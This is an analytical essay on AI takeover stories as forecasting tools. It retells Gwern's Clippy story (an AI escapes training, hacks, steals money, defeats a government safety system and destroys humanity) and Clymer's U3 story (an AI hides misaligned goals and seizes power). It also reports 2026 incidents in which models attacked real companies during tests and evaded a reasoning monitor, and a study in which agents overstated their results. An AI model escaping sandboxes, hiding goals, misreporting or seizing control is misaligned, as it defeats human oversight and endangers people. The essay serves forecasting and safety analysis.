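# Fictional AI Takeover Stories as a Forecasting Method

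## What are AI takeover stories, and what do their authors intend?

An AI takeover story is a fictional narrative in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system gains control over humanity, told through concrete events. Novels and films have long depicted such takeovers, usually as a drawn-out war against robots with motives much like human ones, as in *The Terminator*. People who work on AI risk share a narrower kind of story, often on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and the dangers of advanced AI. In these stories, the takeover is quick, the system has no particular malice toward anyone, and the author usually tries to base the plot on how machine learning works. The best-known examples are a 2022 short story by Gwern Branwen and a 2025 one by Joshua Clymer. Both are shorter and looser than scenario documents that assign dates to events, such as *AI 2027*.

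An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its makers did not intend. The definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as quoted by ASIS, an association of security professionals, is wider and covers goals that conflict with the intentions of "developers, users, or society more broadly". Under either definition, a system can be misaligned without being hostile or broken, since it may be very good at doing something nobody wanted.

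A hard takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI within hours, days or weeks, though writers disagree about the boundaries. LessWrong's glossary entry, *AI Takeoff*, defines a hard takeoff as lasting minutes, days or months and a soft one as lasting years or decades. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* compiles about a dozen competing usages. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's, a fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days and a moderate one lasts months or years. Another, from the early AI risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, depends less on speed and more on a single system quickly outgrowing the rest of the world's capacity to control it. The economist Robin Hanson replied that progress was unlikely to be so uneven between one project and the others. Gwern's story describes a hard takeoff in both senses, since it is fast and confined to one system.

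### Gwern's plot

The title of Gwern Branwen's *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) parodies Clippy, the animated paperclip that interrupted Microsoft Office users with offers of help. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on machine learning, posted the story as a reply in a LessWrong thread and then moved it to a personal website. The story's headings mark elapsed time.

In the section "1 Second", a researcher at MoogleBook, a fictional technology company, launches another run of HQU, a program that evolves other programs, because he needs error bars to satisfy a reviewer. HQU generates random code from elementary operations on graphics chips, tests it in a large family of simulated games, and keeps whatever earns more reward, which is a numerical score. In time it reinvents neural networks and the methods for training them. An international agreement requires companies to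 report runs above 50,000 petaflop-days of computing, and a reportable run needs a month's notice and an ethics board's approval. This run stays under the limit, and he would miss his deadline if it didn't.

In "1 Minute" the researcher goes out drinking, and the narrator explains what HQU is learning from. Many of its tasks reward action because the company would rather sell systems that act than systems that only answer. Even the plain text in its training data was written by people with goals, so imitating it well requires modeling their beliefs and skills. By "1 Hour" HQU has found that seizing control of the environment solves more problems than any method specific to one task. Then a small improvement starts to compound. Gwern lists several possible causes (a missing constant, a repaired memory fault, a chip error that grants too many resources, or luck) without choosing one.

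The plot turns in "1 Day". At three in the morning, with nobody watching the logs, HQU "groks" a set of tasks, the field's term for suddenly going from memorising examples to understanding what underlies them. The change shows up as a small bump on the company's graphs, but HQU has learned the concept of being an agent in a world, one whose reward comes from a piece of software much like other software it has learned to manipulate. Soon afterwards it reads an old web page with a dialogue about an evil AI named Clippy, which behaves well only until it is strong enough not to, and then covers everything in paperclips. The company's censors had removed sensitive terms from the training text, but their list did not include "paperclip".

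HQU then calculates the expected value of acting like Clippy. Because Clippy's history resembles its own and fiction sometimes predicts fact, HQU gives the thought "I am Clippy" a probability of 0.001 per cent, or one in 100,000. It imagines Clippy's story ending with Clippy in control of the computers that assign the reward, free to set the number as high as it likes. HQU knows that its makers would call this cheating and does not care. Leaving aside the consequences of failure, a gamble with those odds is worth taking if the prize exceeds 100,000 ordinary rewards, and the imagined prize is far larger. So HQU leans slightly towards what Clippy would do, such as learning to break into computers.

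HQU then notices this leaning. An AI that is Clippy would act this way more often than one that is not, so HQU's own conduct is evidence that it is Clippy. By Bayes' rule, the odds rise in proportion to how much better that hypothesis predicts the conduct. The higher probability makes the conduct worse, which raises the probability again. At 0.1 per cent, it is climbing by one unit of log odds an hour. If the logarithm is natural, HQU would reach even odds in about seven hours, but it gets there sooner. MoogleBook gives its training runs live access to the web because stale copies of websites make poor practice, and HQU breaks into a badly built site and copies itself out. A safe AI would not have done that, so the escape settles whether HQU is Clippy, and the narrator uses that name from here on.

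Clippy cannot tell whether anyone has noticed its escape. Nobody has, because the researcher is asleep. If it is undetected, its best chance of success would be to wait for years. But it exists as a single copy on one machine and would not survive discovery, so it decides to move fast.

"1 Week" runs from one Friday to the next. Clippy steals several hundred million dollars from a cryptocurrency, and on Saturday it starts spending the money on rented computing power. On Sunday it uses that power to find a flaw in common software and spreads to about a billion devices. On Monday it fills social media with quarrels and slander, so that the security researchers who have spotted something odd are too busy defending themselves to investigate.

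The most careful safety work in the story fails that same Monday. LevAIthan, a government system, consists of many sub-human models that pass each other messages in readable language, with people and frozen models swapped in at random to keep the messages honest. This design makes it safe but very slow. After most of a day, it recommends "push the big red button". The middle managers who read the recommendation are authorized to double-check it but not to act on it, so they order a second run. Clippy wrecks the facility during their audit.

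On Tuesday Clippy gains a secret private supercomputer and uses most of its stolen devices to train a successor. On Wednesday investigators link the thefts to the infected machines. On Thursday the better-organised parts of the internet shut themselves down, which takes law-abiding companies offline and starts a global recession but leaves most of the infected network running. The successor, Clippy2, comes online the same day.

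The system first matches the best human minds across nearly the whole range of abilities on the second Friday. It considers the earlier Clippy to have been useful for little more than finding bugs. So a program well short of genius, with enough stolen hardware, carries out most of the takeover before the takeoff, if takeoff means the climb from human level upwards. Gwern mostly implies the end of humanity, through nanomachines and a long list of careless practices that owners of nuclear weapons are supposed to avoid. In "1 Month", Clippy turns to possible rivals among the stars, and the remaining missiles launch. The headings "1 Year", "1 Decade" and "1 Century" follow with no text under them.

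### Known parts, read twice

Gwern's stated purpose is narrow. In the preface, Gwern invites readers to imagine a hard takeoff "using solely known sorts of NN & scaling effects", meaning neural networks and the regular ways their performance changes with size, data and computing power. Gwern offers the story as a way to "defamiliarize the 2022 state of machine learning", or make results that researchers had grown used to look strange again. The story is set in "20XX", and Gwern attaches no probability to any of it. Gwern is presumably writing for readers who think a hard takeoff would need some undiscovered ingredient.

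The plot depends on scaling effects. When Clippy rents its first large block of computing power, the narrator applies a rule of thumb from game-playing programs that ten times more search adds roughly 200 Elo points, the unit of chess ratings. A 200-point advantage lets a player win about three games in four against a formerly equal opponent. At the same rate, a hundred times more search would win ten games in eleven. Later the narrator says a model a thousand times larger is about seven times smarter, seven being roughly the natural logarithm of 1,000. Gwern is open about these diminishing returns. The takeoff comes from combining gains (stolen hardware, better training methods, easily made copies, and search on top of everything) until modest returns add up to something no human institution can match.

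"Known sorts" is looser than it sounds, though. HQU runs on a tenth generation of Google-style AI chips, in a world that has solved continual learning, the problem of getting a network to learn new things without losing old ones. Gwern extrapolates from the research of 2022, when nobody could have run HQU.

The most openly argumentative passage in *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* comes late in the story. The narrator assures the reader that Clippy2 has no consciousness or true understanding and only "fake-plans" and "fake-learns", then adds in brackets that the deaths are real. When a LessWrong reader asked whether Gwern meant this, Gwern answered that it was mockery with a serious point behind it. The point was that a missing inner life has no bearing on safety unless it leaves some permanent gap in what a system can do.

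The story's presentation is also part of its method. The text links to many research papers, and in the LessWrong thread Gwern asked whether the website should show it twice, first without the links and then with them, so that readers would first think it was "super fake and made up technobabble" and then discover how much of the jargon referred to published work. A commenter guessed that ten people would skim for every one who read both versions. Gwern also doubted that a switch for showing the links would help, because first-time readers almost never use a feature they have to turn on.

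The solution was a "reader mode", which Gwern's newsletter, *March 2022 News* (2022), announced together with the story. It hides the links, footnotes and most other page elements unless the reader hovers over them. When the reader scrolls to the end, the mode switches off and all the links appear, along with an annotated bibliography. Readers are meant to disbelieve the story on the first reading, then see from the sources on the second that their disbelief was misplaced.

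It is hard to tell how well this works. One reader reported using the page exactly as Gwern had planned. Others saw the version with visible links and were divided. The number of links gave one person "mild existential terror", while another called them a Gish gallop, a debater's trick of making more claims than an opponent can check. Several regulars thought that charge unfair. Someone who knew most of the cited papers still could not work out how HQU was supposed to be built. Readers also disputed technical details, some at length. Even a sound link supports only the part of the story it is attached to. A link can show that networks sometimes grok a task, for example, but the step from there to a program with a concept of itself is Gwern's own. Gwern told one critic that the hope was for people to learn from the nonfiction references and think about them more flexibly, instead of treating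 each as an isolated result of minor interest.

### Clymer's two years

Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025) reaches a similar outcome more slowly. This summary follows a machine-written abstract in an online bibliography. In early 2025, AI models that can operate computers are improving at an accelerating pace, and one company uses loops of self-improvement to train a far more powerful successor, U3, which automates the company's research. People worry about U3's goals and about reasoning they can no longer follow, but commercial and geopolitical competition is intense, and they mostly do not act on these concerns. U3 has developed misaligned goals and conceals them. It becomes superintelligent, secretly takes control of its makers' infrastructure and spreads to other countries, then causes a war between major powers and a global epidemic. Using hidden industrial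 bases and human collaborators, it outpaces the remaining governments and finally confines the few survivors to managed environments. The abstract presents the scenario as plausible, which is a weaker claim than a prediction.

Gwern's story moves faster than Clymer's overall, but it is less clear how their takeoff speeds compare. Gwern's program goes from a routine job to control of the planet in about a month. Clymer's plot takes about two years, but it starts with systems well short of U3, and the abstract gives no figure for the time between human-level AI and superintelligence. If that transition took most of the two years, it would be a moderate takeoff in Bostrom's terms and a soft one under LessWrong's glossary. If it took U3 a few weeks near the middle, the story would contain a hard takeoff within a longer political drama.

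The two systems also go wrong for different reasons. HQU wants reward from the beginning, as it was trained to, and becomes dangerous when it realizes it could seize the source of the reward. It gets both the plan and the motivation to act from reading about a fictional character by chance. One LessWrong reader found that mechanism very implausible but still asked whether Gwern could keep web crawlers off the page, in case a future model read it. In the abstract of Clymer's story, U3's goals emerge during development, while its thinking is becoming harder for people to read, rather than through chance.

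The stories also differ in how many people's decisions the takeover depends on. Gwern's story needs very few before the escape. The researcher starts a run just small enough to avoid review, his employer has already connected such runs to the web, and after that people mostly fail to look. Even someone watching the logs might have missed HQU's small bump. The managers at LevAIthan do make a choice, but too late to matter. Clymer's plot depends on many more decisions, made by characters who have two years of warnings but fear losing to rivals. The company keeps handing its research to a system that worries its own staff, governments go to war on fabricated intelligence, and some people knowingly work for the winning side.

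## Are the details of the stories plausible?

"Plausible" is an awkward word for judging a takeover story because readers disagree about what probability it implies. In the LessWrong thread on *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, one commenter called it "plausible" that Gwern was overwhelming readers with links, and asked for evidence. Another commenter, Rob Bensinger, was astonished, because he took the word to mean at least 10 per cent likely, and in that context more like 50. The first commenter had meant a hypothesis that nothing obvious ruled out, with a probability of about 1 per cent. Other readers, including native speakers, also disagreed about the meaning.

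Bensinger also gave an example in which he would call only one of two equally likely outcomes plausible. If an urn holds a hundred numbered balls, he would call drawing ball 23 plausible, because no other ball has a better chance. If 99 of the balls instead come in three colours and the last is black, he would not call drawing black plausible, though its chance is also 1 per cent.

The weaker sense of "plausible" is more useful for checking a plot. A detail is plausible in this sense if no known fact excludes it and someone can describe a mechanism that would produce it. How likely the detail is and how much the plot depends on it are separate questions. An author can replace some details without changing anything else.

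### From board games to the world

Gwern's rule of thumb is that ten times more search adds 200 Elo points. Ignoring draws, a player rated D points above an opponent wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)). For D = 200, this is 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 76 per cent. A hundred times more search adds 400 points, which raises the probability to 1/1.1, or about 91 per cent. Each tenfold increase multiplies the odds of winning by about 3.2, so the odds grow as the square root of computing power. At ten thousand times, which Clippy passes on the Sunday, the formula gives 99 per cent, although the narrator has stopped using Elo by then.

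Gwern's figure of 200 points looks low compared with the best measurements. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 models to play Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. The models used AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns by playing against itself. Ten times more training raised a model's rating by about 500 Elo points, and a player with twice its opponent's computing power won about two games in three. Gwern's figure is for search during play, which Jones also measured. Ten times more training had about the same effect as fifteen times more search, which implies that ten times more search adds over 400 points. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found that Elo also rises with the logarithm of computing power in Connect Four and Pentago.

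The story is weakest where the narrator extends the rule to any "game", including proving theorems and analysing source code, because an Elo rating describes contests with fixed rules and a clear winner. Even in Hex, when Jones gave a trained network more search, its rating rose along an S-shaped curve and then flattened. Perfect play also needed seven times as much computing power for each step up in board size, so a hundredfold increase is enough for a board only a little over two cells wider. Jones warned that the smooth pattern might be peculiar to Hex.

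Nobody has measured how many Elo points an AI gains at deceiving a government from ten times more search, or whether Elo points mean anything for that task, and correct arithmetic can't replace that measurement. High scores also carry over imperfectly to ordinary jobs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on actual work from Epoch AI, a research group. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's own capabilities index.

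However, the plot doesn't depend on Elo, only on extra hardware helping a great deal with finding software flaws. That task is fairly game-like, because a program can try an attack and see whether it works. The rule of thumb is more plausible there than in the social media campaign that follows, where a failed attempt may alert the target.

### Money and scattered machines

Clippy's first money comes from a fault in a cryptocurrency built on zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. The fault is in its floating-point arithmetic, the format in which computers approximate fractions. An anonymous commenter who worked with such proofs every day objected that nobody builds them with floating-point numbers. Practical systems use whole numbers, and a proof that takes about a second to compute might take minutes or hours in floating point.

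Gwern replied that the choice was deliberate. Cryptocurrency projects make bizarre decisions (one of them abandoned binary for base three), and a careless conversion somewhere in a library could let floating-point numbers in. Designers who wanted to hide something in convoluted code might even welcome the inefficiency, which is the explanation in the story. The critic is probably right about competent systems, but there are probably plenty of incompetent ones, as Gwern argues. The plot doesn't depend much on who is right, because Clippy could have started with the theft it commits later, when it runs short of money and steals another half a billion dollars by deceiving a game company's employees.

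The same critic's complaint about hardware is more serious. The critic, who had written software for supercomputers, thought it absurd that HQU could move to a scattered network of cloud machines and come "within 5 orders of magnitude" of its original performance. The critic gave no calculation for that figure, a factor of 100,000, but the underlying problem is real, because parts of a large neural network must constantly exchange results and ordinary internet connections are slow.

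Gwern concedes some of this within the story. At first, the escaped program runs as slowly as it would on a laptop. It later rents better machines, but the connections between them are too poor for training a new model. It uses the computing power for search instead, which can be divided into pieces that hardly need to communicate.

This answer no longer works once Clippy uses most of its stolen devices to train a successor. By the narrator's count, Clippy can spare half a billion devices for a week, while HQU had 4,096 chips, each worth at least eight ordinary devices, for a day. That gives Clippy 3.5 billion device-days to HQU's 33,000 or so, roughly 100,000 times as much. If the critic's penalty applied to the whole network, Clippy would have only as much effective compute as HQU had.

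Gwern solves this by having Clippy discover a better training method that cuts decades of training to days. The takeoff is the one point where the plot seems to need an undiscovered technique, although the story is supposed to use only known kinds of network. A stolen data centre could replace the scattered devices, and Gwern gives Clippy a secret supercomputer, but a takeover that relied on a few large machines would be easier to stop.

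### Clippy's reward, and reading about Clippy

A reader questioned why HQU would care how much reward Clippy gets, since two systems may measure reward on unrelated scales, and a huge number on one could be meaningless on the other. In the text, though, HQU never comes to value paperclips. It imagines Clippy's plan and applies its own reward estimate to the result, so there is only one scale.

The same reader also doubted that HQU would maximise expected reward. In training, reward strengthens whatever a system has just done, which does not necessarily produce a system that ranks plans by the reward they will bring. Gwern gives HQU a component that predicts reward and uses the predictions to guide its actions, so HQU ranks plans this way only because the story stipulates it. The component must also predict the reward from controlling the planet, a situation far outside its training, and the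 narrator calls the outcome "obvious" without explaining why.

Another commenter asked why a program that can rewrite its reward would bother with conquest, when it could set the reward to infinity and stop. Someone suggested that HQU's number format might not be able to represent infinity, but the commenter replied that the standard floating-point format can. A third objection was that HQU could just as well read about a well-behaved AI and decide it was one, or try behaving well first, since Clippy's reward would still be available later. A defender of the story granted that this might happen but expected HQU to defect anyway, especially if its safety training was poor.

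In the story, a program behaves badly because it has read about bad programs, and researchers have since tested a version of this idea. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), varying only the material about AI. They trained one version on ordinary web text and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out, including villains such as HAL 9000. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well in high-stakes situations. These documents included research papers, news articles, science fiction and film plots.

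The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. They based one scenario on a passage in *AI 2027* in which an AI system designs its own successor. They had written synthetic documents about situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. They wrote none for the other 1,503, to see whether any effect would extend to situations the documents didn't cover. The table gives the share of misaligned choices.

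| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

So the usual talk about AI does make these models choose worse. Adding more examples of AI behaving badly had little effect, and none on the questions without matching documents. Adding good examples had by far the largest effect, and much of it remained after the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. When Tice and colleagues also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the ordinary one. The model given extra bad examples throughout its training also ended up better than the ordinary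 one. The researchers suggest that later training may correct bad behaviour more easily in a model already trained on examples of it.

These models are small, with 6.9 billion parameters, and could not have carried out a complicated scheme. They answered two-option questions, which measure a tendency rather than an ability. The researchers trained each version only once and did not use the reinforcement learning now common at leading companies. They also mixed fiction with other kinds of writing, so the main results do not isolate the effect of stories.

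HQU's conversion is a different process. HQU reads a page or two and reasons its way into an identity, whereas the experiment used billions of tokens of synthetic documents. The results fit the looser claim that what a model reads shapes how it predicts an AI will act. A reader in the LessWrong thread proposed flooding the internet with stories about friendly AI, and another commenter replied that HQU would find nothing in such stories to raise its reward. That may be true of HQU, but something like the proposal worked for the language models in the experiment.

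### Papers that do no work

The dispute over Gwern's references was partly about the phrase "implicit tree search à la MuZero", which describes what HQU learns. MuZero is a game-playing program from DeepMind, and tree search means exploring possible sequences of moves. A critic objected that MuZero's designers built the search in explicitly, so the link did not show a network learning to search by itself. A defender replied that MuZero trains its network to predict what the explicit search will find, and the network might learn some internal searching along the way. The critic said that the paper offered no evidence of this, but that a version of MuZero that beat people at Go with the search switched off would be convincing.

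A reader who knew the literature well had a similar complaint about grokking. Gwern's plot requires HQU to improve suddenly, but not to memorise its examples first, as a model does in grokking. Any other sudden gain would work. The takeover doesn't depend on MuZero's example either.

The same reader also objected that if HQU builds its picture of the world within a single run, it should lose that picture when the run ends. Gwern answers that HQU copies what it has learned into the next episode. The reader's other objection is harder to answer. If computers in 20XX can run the enormous number of trials that HQU's evolutionary search needs, simpler programs should have been able to use the same hardware more efficiently, which raises the question of why none of them had already taken over. Gwern says that HQU was lucky and had unusually stable training, but this is a better explanation of HQU's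 success than of every earlier system's failure.

### Factories and power

An AI could control computers without controlling the things that keep them running. One commenter's main objection to hard takeoff stories had always been that new goods require factories, and factories require physical labour. A patient AI could quietly order equipment with stolen money, but Clippy makes itself conspicuous within days, while people can still switch things off. Another commenter thought people could shut down the main internet exchanges and data centres in minutes. If Clippy killed everyone, no one would be left to run the power plants, mines and pipelines it depends on.

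Gwern replied that critics kept overlooking the nuclear war and the engineered plagues, and that shutting down the internet was harder than it sounded. Russia had spent about a decade preparing to isolate its own network and had only partly succeeded. Computers alone would also need far less electricity than computers plus a civilisation, and with humanity gone there would be time to secure a power supply. The second commenter accepted that Clippy could kill everyone but argued that it would still be vulnerable afterwards. It would have to spend years rebuilding mines, refineries and power stations with whatever robots already existed, and for much of that time a single supply-chain failure or a solar storm could destroy it.

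By the end, the two sides disagreed more about Clippy's fate than about humanity's. That disagreement hardly matters for the people in the story, but the later part of the plot is weak as a forecast of speed. Gwern's references are mostly about machine learning, and results about neural networks are little help in estimating how long it takes to restart a refinery.

### The escapes of 2026

The escape in Gwern's story requires a company to let a model reach the live internet, the model to break into someone else's computer, and nobody to notice for a while. All of this happened in 2026. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an AI company, and four other services (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems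 of three organisations during tests. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January.

Anthropic published a fuller assessment in September. The models were doing security exercises in which they had to find a hidden piece of information. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed, and then got into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, assuming it was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped once it realised its surroundings were real, but when the researchers re-ran it from earlier points, it usually carried on.

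Anthropic at first treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation, but it later decided that it had given those statements too much weight. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 record to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic called this biased reasoning and recklessness. In a simulated version of such an exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. A monitor that read the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

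Gwern's story differs from these events in the program's motive. HQU breaks out to secure its reward, whereas the Anthropic researchers found no goal beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between copies and no attempt to hide what had happened. The incidents make the escape look much more plausible than it did in 2022, and suggest that it requires neither Clippy nor a concept of self, only a program that pursues its task too single-mindedly. They provide little support for the next step, in which the escaped program sets out to protect itself from everyone. METR, an independent evaluator, is investigating the four cases, and its findings could change these conclusions.

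OpenAI has since cut off the kind of internet access that HQU used during training. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported the decision in October, after a series of incidents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes training without live internet access and a system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. MoogleBook's policy of allowing internet access during training was therefore realistic until recently. The same plot set at OpenAI today would need a fault in the barrier, which is plausible given Anthropic's misconfiguration.

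Gwern's ordering of abilities fits events less well. The first escaped Clippy cannot solve any of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, yet it can steal a fortune and infect a billion devices. One of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI in November 2026, and no takeover occurred. Mathematical skill beyond the first Clippy's is evidently not enough for a takeover. This does not refute the story, since Clippy also has a motive and a great deal of stolen hardware, but it is evidence against using a system's best performance to measure how close it is to taking control.

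### Automating the researchers

Clymer's plot depends on a different premise, that an AI system can take over a company's research and make its successors improve much faster. Without this, U3 would not become superintelligent within two years. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028, about a year after Clymer's two years end.

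OpenAI's later figures, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), show rapid but uneven progress. In October its agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of assigned tasks without help, up from 23 per cent in March, counting only tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Udinmwen reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that the agents succeeded in 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of the time at writing complex code for running models. These rates cover only the tasks researchers chose to delegate, which are probably not a representative sample of research. Still, the completion rate doubled in seven months, and Clymer's story requires that sort of growth. OpenAI cautioned in September that research as a whole would probably speed up less than such measures, because it has many other bottlenecks, and that people still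 set its priorities and judged its results.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that came closer to testing the whole job of AI research. AI agents had to invent a new training technique, and their results were compared with the gain from one that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents had not seen the researchers' paper and could run experiments costing thousands of dollars. The best attempt, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. The agents' own write-ups overstated these results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the technique, so their scores are weaker evidence that AI can invent one.

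This is one technique, and a different one might have suited the agents better. Still, doing someone else's task is different from finding an idea worth pursuing, and Clymer's U3 has to do both. If invention stays difficult for AI, an author could keep the rest of the plot and have people supply the ideas, but the two-year timeline in the title would be hard to defend. Waiting for a clear signal that the bottleneck has gone may not help much. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded for METR that the abilities relevant to automating AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

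## What can an invented story teach a forecaster?

Every step in a takeover story could be technically possible and the story could still be a poor guide to the future, because the steps may be very unlikely to all happen. Yudkowsky made the general case against learning about AI from fiction in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). More than half the time he brought up advanced AI, the first reply was about *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. He thought these stories distorted people's judgement even though nobody claimed they were true.

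### One path through the future

Yudkowsky starts from the fact that authors have to entertain. He quotes Bostrom, who asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, without warning and with nothing to replace it. That may be much more probable than human heroes beating an army of robots, but it would be dull to watch. Gwern's story mostly avoids this distortion, because humanity loses within weeks and hardly fights back.

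Yudkowsky's main objection, which applies to Gwern's story as much as to Hollywood films, is that an author has to pick one outcome and describe it, while an unsure forecaster can spread probability over many outcomes or admit to not knowing. He illustrated this with a mock adventure scene in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, a crowbar with 20 per cent and a black discus with 45 per cent, while scholars disagree about whether a monster has already eaten him.

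The author's choices then reach the reader together, under a short label. The question of whether the future will be like *The Matrix* contains dozens of assumptions, though it sounds like a single idea. Yudkowsky measures the evidence such a hypothesis needs in bits, each of which doubles its odds. Suppose a very specific hypothesis starts at odds of 1 to 2^100. After 98 bits its odds are 1 to 4, a probability of 20 per cent, and seven more bits bring it to about 97 per cent. Nearly all the evidence is needed to show that the hypothesis deserves attention at all, and a person who takes it from a film has skipped gathering that evidence.

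A debate that begins with *The Terminator* starts in the wrong place, because people ask who would win the war instead of what kinds of mind someone could build or how much depends on the starting conditions. They also treat the film as a historical case. Yudkowsky caught himself doing this when someone cited Tunç Blumenthal, a character in a Vernor Vinge novel, as a sign that connecting brains to computers would not add much intelligence. He objected that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realised that Tunç did not exist. The example showed only that Vinge had chosen to write him that way, so it deserved the same weight as Vinge's opinion on the subject.

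Some of the LessWrong discussion of Gwern's story has the same flaw. Readers argued about whether HQU's number format could represent infinity. That question is worth asking about real programs, but readers can't answer it by examining HQU, which has only the number format that Gwern gives it.

### Poland and the forecasters

A detailed story can also seem more probable than a vague one, even though adding details can only make a story less probable. Two events together can't be more probable than either alone, because whenever both happen, each one happens. Judging the combination more probable is called the conjunction fallacy.

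The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982 (*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, 1983). Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and that suspension. The forecasters also answered a question about oil, and 245 students answered one about a flood that would drown more than a thousand people. The figures are geometric means.

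| Outcome in 1983 | Outcome alone | With a cause added | Added cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | 0.14% | 0.47% | Russia invades Poland |
| US oil consumption falls 30% | 0.22% | 0.36% | Oil prices rise dramatically |
| Flood in North America | 2.2% | 3.1% | Earthquake in California |

The forecasters rated an invasion and the suspension together as over three times as probable as the suspension alone. Tversky and Kahneman think people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are to happen. The first judgement gives a higher number, which raises people's estimate for both happening.

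The wording of the question greatly affects the answer. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 per cent gave the second group the higher figure, even though it is part of the first. When they asked instead how many men out of 100 fitted each description, only 25 per cent made the mistake. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer later argued that many such biases largely disappear when people reason about frequencies. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, finds this persuasive as a criticism of the theory but not as a reason to dismiss the findings. Readers of a takeover story could likewise ask in how many of 100 possible futures the whole plot would happen.

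In *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky applied the experiment to futurists and asked readers to consider how many details their favourite one adds to a prediction.

### Ten details at 80 per cent

Suppose a takeover story has ten details, and each is 80 per cent likely if all the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole story is 0.8 to the power of ten, or about 11 per cent. The first four details together are less likely than not to happen. A story with twenty such details would be about 1 per cent likely, and one with ten details at 90 per cent each would be about 35 per cent likely.

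Takeover could still be likely even if this story is not, because a different series of events could end the same way. If q is the probability of takeover in the futures where this story does not happen, the total probability of takeover is 0.11 + 0.89q. That is about 20 per cent if q is 10 per cent, and about 55 per cent if q is 50 per cent. If the ten estimates are right, the probability of takeover is therefore at least 11 per cent. The story does not help to estimate q, which is usually what people disagree about.

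Replaceable details, such as Clippy's cryptocurrency theft, make the story less likely without changing the probability of takeover. If a step has no substitute, doubts about it are also reasons to doubt takeover.

Tversky and Kahneman also warned that scenarios make people overestimate the chance of outcomes that need a chain of likely steps, such as the success of a plan. People underestimate the chance of outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan. Takeover fits both descriptions. The AI has to succeed at one step after another, and a story that shows it doing so probably makes this look too easy. But takeover is also the failure of a careful plan to keep control, and someone who rejects each story as unlikely may forget how many ways it could happen.

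A forecaster can add the probabilities of several stories only if no two of them can both happen. People are bad at following this rule.

### 158 per cent

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about twenty years measuring the accuracy of political experts. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he also tested a method that consultants sell as a cure for overconfidence. He had experts imagine several futures and write a full story for each, on the possible break-up of Canada and on the Japanese economy.

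The economist Bryan Caplan describes the results in *Mind Wide Open* (2006). Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for the different outcomes added up to about 100 per cent. Afterwards, their probabilities for Canada added up to 158 per cent on average, and they had also raised their estimates for events that did not happen. LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of the book, writes that the effect grew with the amount of detail and was larger for scenarios of change than for scenarios of continuity. He says there is limited evidence that accuracy fell.

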